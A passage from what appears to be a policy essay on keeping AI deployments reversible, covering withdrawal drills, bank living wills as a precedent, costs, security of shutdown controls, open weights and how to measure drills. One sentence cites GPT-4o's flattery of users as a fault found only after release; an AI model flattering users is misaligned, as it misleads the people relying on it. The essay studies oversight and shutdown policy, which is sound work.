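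Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes are not enough when people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. Requiring developers to practise withdrawal in drills has a similar advantage, since a regulator can measure how long a withdrawal takes without knowing anyone's beliefs.

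### When only use reveals the flaw

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning that requires real use. In the hospital example, the difference changes the value of waiting:

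| Choice | Time reveals the flaw | Only use reveals the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, no way back | $4 million | $4 million |
| Wait a year | $8 million | $2 million |
| Deploy now, free withdrawal | $10 million | $10 million |

If only use reveals the flaw, the hospital group learns nothing by waiting and only postpones the average gain of $2 million a year. It can do a little better than full irreversible deployment by using the model for only some patients. If the chance of discovering the flaw equals the share of patients, the best share is two thirds, which is worth $4.7 million. Being able to withdraw the model then adds $5.3 million to the best alternative, compared with $2 million if time alone reveals the flaw.

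Many of the faults described in earlier sections, including GPT-4o's flattery and Cloudflare's leak, were discovered only once the systems were in use. Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. A reversibility requirement could therefore speed up some deployments that a cautious regulator would otherwise delay. As with any technology that is controlled after release, this approach works only if the harm done before the model is withdrawn is tolerable.

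### Living wills for banks

The closest regulatory model is the bank "living will", a plan for closing a large bank without damaging the rest of the financial system. During the crisis of 2007–2008, governments rescued banks because letting them fail seemed worse. Investors who expect such rescues lend to big banks too cheaply, which lets the banks take more risk. Nobody will believe a government's promise not to rescue a bank again if closing the bank would still be a disaster.

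The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large US financial institutions to write living wills, partly to make this threat credible. If regulators reject a plan, they can impose penalties. They rejected all eleven plans from the biggest banks in 2014, according to Better Markets' *Breathing Life Into Living Wills*. After rejecting Wells Fargo's plan in December 2016, they barred the bank from setting up international bank entities and from buying non-bank subsidiaries.

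*Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) tested whether investors took the threat seriously. It compared banks that had to write living wills with a weighted mix of banks that didn't, using data from 2009 to 2016. Living wills raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or about 10% of its total funding costs. The effect was larger for banks more important to the financial system, and the cost of deposits hardly changed.

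Cetorelli and Traina interpret the increase as a cut of about $42 billion a year in the subsidy that banks got from expected rescues. Other new rules also affected large banks in those years, so living wills may not explain the whole increase. But the requirement began at different times for banks of different sizes, which makes its effect easier to separate from that of the other rules.

Regulators did not carry out the threat when banks failed in March 2023. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) describes how US regulators set aside the planned approach for Silicon Valley Bank, which had submitted a living will in 2022. They guaranteed the deposits that insurance didn't cover, and the Federal Reserve provided emergency support for the whole banking sector. Swiss regulators also had a plan for Credit Suisse but chose a bailout instead.

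Zhang gives two reasons. A plan for closing one bank can't calm a panic that is spreading to others, and regulators are very unlikely to try an untested tool when a mistake could cause mass unemployment. Zhang proposes extending the system to banks just below the largest, so that regulators can gain experience where a mistake would do less harm. Cetorelli and Traina's result measures what investors expected by 2016, so it may still be right, but the events of 2023 are better evidence of what regulators do in an emergency.

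For AI, this is a strong argument against relying on written plans. A government that has never seen a hospital work without its model probably won't order the model suspended just because a document describes how the hospital would cope.

The comparison with banks has limits, though. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which closes failed US banks, often takes over a bank on Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning under a new owner or manager. Customers keep their accounts. When an AI model is dangerous, the service itself has to stop, so moving it to another company would not help. The FDIC has also handled more than 3,500 bank failures since 1933, while no agency has comparable experience with AI models.

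A failing bank also forces a decision when it runs out of money, whereas a dangerous model may keep working well for most users, which makes a decision easy to postpone. But drills are much more practical for AI than for banking, because a hospital can switch a model off for an hour and then back on, while a bank can't practise going bankrupt.

### Cost, delay and lost benefits

Drills cost money and can delay useful products. A $500,000 drill would be worthwhile for the hospital group, even if it caused a three-month delay that cost another $500,000 in expected benefits, because the option to withdraw is worth at least $2 million. The same drill would be a waste for a tool that summarises meetings. It makes sense to limit the requirement to critical uses and let organisations start on a small scale while their old procedure is still running.

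People also lose a model's benefits while it is off. If a model prevents two serious medical errors a day, a ten-day suspension allows 20 errors. A fallback that prevents three quarters of those errors would leave five.

The strong version of the condition has the most serious drawback because it can keep a lifesaving model out of use for years. A more reasonable condition would require a substitute that prevents intolerable harm, even if it is slower or less accurate than the model. A hospital could then adopt a better diagnostic model as long as its doctors could still read the most urgent scans themselves.

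### An advantage for large companies

A drill that costs $200,000 a year would take 20% of a company's revenue if it earns $1 million a year, but 0.02% if it earns $1 billion. Hospitals might also prefer large suppliers because those suppliers have more staff to take part in drills. Requiring drills could therefore increase dependence on a few companies, which would make withdrawing a model more disruptive.

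Shared drills would reduce this burden. A cloud host could withdraw one model for an hour from every customer that volunteers, so small application makers could take part without organising anything themselves. The requirement also gives hospitals a reason to pay for a second model, which may come from a smaller developer. These points only partly answer the objection, so a regulator should probably subsidise drills for small companies or accept simpler ones where little depends on the product.

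### Careless release

Developers may test a model less before release if withdrawing it seems easy. Suppose reversibility halves the average harm from a faulty release but leads developers to release three times as many faulty models. Total harm then rises by half.

A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping pre-release tests separate from the reversibility requirement, so that passing a drill doesn't excuse a failed safety test. This matters most when a single use of the model could do permanent harm. For an assistant that sorts appointment requests, somewhat faster release may be desirable for the reason Gans gives.

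### Attacks on the shutdown controls

A control that can stop a model in every hospital is an attractive target. An attacker who took it over could cause the disruption that the requirement is meant to limit, and might also block the control so that nobody could use it in an emergency.

Requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes misuse harder but can slow down a legitimate shutdown. Suppose each approver is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others. If there are only two approvers and both must agree, approval is impossible almost 10% of the time. If any two of three approvers can authorize it, this drops to about 0.7%, and an attacker still has to take over two accounts. Separate controls for each product or region would also limit what one attack can do.

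A developer that can suspend a model already has a control worth attacking, whether or not the law requires one. Drills and fallbacks would reduce the damage if someone misused that control, so on balance the risk of misuse affects how to design the controls more than whether to require reversibility.

### Arbitrary suspension by governments

A government may suspend models too readily if doing so causes little disruption. In June 2026, Anthropic complained that officials had given it no clear standard, which shows that the worry is realistic. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reported in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

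Reversibility also makes each unjustified suspension less harmful. If preparation cuts the cost of disruption from $1 billion to $100 million, a government would have to order ten times as many unjustified suspensions to do the same damage. But the developer would still lose revenue, and critics of a government that uses suspensions to punish a company would still have reason to object.

Leaving hospitals unable to cope with a suspension is a poor way to restrain a government, because it also obstructs justified suspensions. Rules for using the suspension power are a better protection. A law could require a published standard of evidence, a time limit on each order and a quick appeal. Without such limits, developers could reasonably oppose the reversibility requirement.

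### Open weights

No developer can pass a withdrawal test for a model that anyone can download, so a law requiring every model to pass one would in effect ban the release of open weights.

A hospital that runs its own copy, however, can stop using it whenever it likes, so it can pass the same drill as a hospital with a hosted model. The requirement therefore makes more sense for each critical use of an open-weight model than for the model's release. This would not stop criminals from using their own copies, so a government has to consider that danger before the weights are published.

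### Who should carry the duty

Each of the companies between the weights and the patient can prove only part of what a regulator needs to know:

| Party | What it can show | What it may not know or control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How quickly it can stop the model on its own servers | Whether customers can manage without it |
| Cloud host | How quickly it can stop the model on its service | Use of the model elsewhere |
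| Application maker | Whether its product works with another model | Whether users can manage without the product |
| Critical user | Whether its essential work can continue | Which models its suppliers depend on |

It is probably best to make the developer and host responsible for how long withdrawal takes, and the critical user responsible for keeping the disruption within its limit. Application makers would have to tell the user which models their products depend on and test a substitute for each. If the developer carried the whole duty, it would have to test thousands of organisations whose work it doesn't understand, and might refuse to serve hospitals. But a hospital with sole responsibility couldn't make a large developer take part in a drill.

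Someone independent should also check the results. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that accredited private verifiers, supervised by the government, check whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks. These verifiers could also observe withdrawal drills, provided that developers can't choose the most lenient one.

The duty to keep a deployment reversible should grow as people come to depend on the model. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to change once people depend on it. The number of users is a poor trigger for stricter requirements, because a model with ten million casual users may be easier to withdraw than one that ten ambulance services rely on. For a small trial, a regulator could accept a written withdrawal plan. It could require a withdrawal drill once the first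 critical user relies on the model, and a proven substitute once withdrawal could endanger lives.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers some theoretical support for tying a technology's growth to what people have learned about it. In its model, people learn both by using the technology and by waiting, and they can't reverse its growth. The policy that best protects against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It is also the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

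A regulator might let a model expand from five hospitals to 20, and then to 100, only after successful withdrawal drills at each stage. If the drills showed that the model was easy to withdraw, the regulator could allow faster growth than it would for an irreversible technology. Companies might deliberately stay just below each threshold, but that would still limit how many hospitals could lose the model at once.

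### What a test would measure

Suppose 40 hospitals use a model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. During a drill, 30 of them keep 90% of the normal service, eight keep 60%, and two have no substitute and keep nothing. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to withdraw | At most 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Service preserved, on average | At least 75% | 80% |
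| Critical users without a substitute | None | 2 |
| Time to restore | At most 24 hours | 6 hours |

The deployment fails despite its good average, because two hospitals couldn't sort their patients at all. The regulator could let the other 38 continue while those two prepare a substitute.

Time to withdraw should run from the order to withdraw the model until the last request reaches it, including requests from agents already working. Service preserved should count only correct and timely decisions, since a fallback that answers every request badly would otherwise score 100%. Time to restore should include the safety checks and the gradual return of traffic, because an organisation in a hurry may skip both.

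Organisations could make a drill too easy by holding it on a quiet morning with extra staff. A verifier could choose the time at short notice and sometimes forbid the use of related models, to simulate a flaw they share. For the most dangerous work, hospitals could keep the model running in the background during the drill, so that a doctor can step in if the substitute misses an urgent patient.

One successful drill is weak evidence. Even if ten independent drills all succeed, the chance of failure could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Hospitals should therefore repeat the drills regularly, and again whenever the model, the fallback or the staff change substantially.
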